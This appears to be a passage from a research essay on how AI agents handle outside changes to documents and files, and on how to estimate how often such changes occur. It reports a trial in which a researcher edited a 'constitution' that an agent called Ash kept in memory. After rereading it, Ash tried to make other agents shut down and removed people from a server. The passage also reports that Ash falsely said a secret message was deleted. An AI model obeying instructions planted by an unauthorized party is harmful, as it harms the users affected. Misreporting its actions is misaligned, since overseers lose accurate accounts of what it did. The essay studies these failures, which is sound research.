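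In another case, an outside change did harm because the agent rechecked a document. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and save a link to it in its memory. The document stayed on a website where the researcher could edit it. He later added "holidays" with special rules, and when someone reminded Ash to check the constitution, it read the new version and obeyed. It tried to get other agents to shut down, and it removed people from the server after a list of banned members appeared in the document. Ash had up-to-date information but no way to tell whether the person who had changed the document had any right to do so.

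Some changes caused no trouble. When a researcher asked Ash to watch its files until they stopped changing, Ash found that a scheduled program had just updated one of them. It checked again at increasing intervals for about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped. A collection of failures would leave this case out, although it is as informative as a failure about how well agents cope with change.

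Other false beliefs in the trial arose without any outside change. Ash reset its mail program to delete a secret message and reported that the message was gone, but its owner could still see the message in the mailbox on the provider's website. HORIZON's environment category would cover this too, since the agent wrongly believed its action had changed the environment.

These agents' activity was also unrepresentative of office work. Most of their actions began with a request from a person, they rarely continued a project by themselves, and many of the changes they met were deliberate attacks. Their failures show that outside changes can cause harm in practice, but not that such changes often ruin ordinary long tasks.

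### How often does the world change at work?

The failure model depends on *L*, the number of relevant changes per hour, and there seems to be no good estimate of *L* for any kind of office work. The closest measurements are of changed click targets on a test computer and expired tasks on public websites. They don't show how often a colleague edits a document that an agent has read and still needs.

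Estimating *L* would take a lot of observation but no new technology. If changes arrive independently, the relative uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number recorded, so about 100 relevant changes would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. At the invented rate of one every ten hours, that means about 1,000 hours of work. Even at that rate, about one 30-hour trial in twenty would pass without a relevant change, so the true rate could still be that high after a trial with none.

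The six agents in the trial by Shapira and colleagues could have run for up to 2,000 hours in total, but they were idle for much of that time. The published chat logs record what people and agents wrote, but not what happened to the files and services around them.

Companies may already hold better data. Shared documents, calendars and code repositories often keep a history of who changed what and when, and an agent's scaffold can record what it read. Researchers could match the two to count how often someone else changed an item between the moment an agent read it and the end of the run. Many of those edits wouldn't matter to the task, so the count would give an upper limit on *L* for the items covered. Someone would then have to review a sample of the edits, including edits from successful runs, and decide which would have made the agent's next steps wrong.
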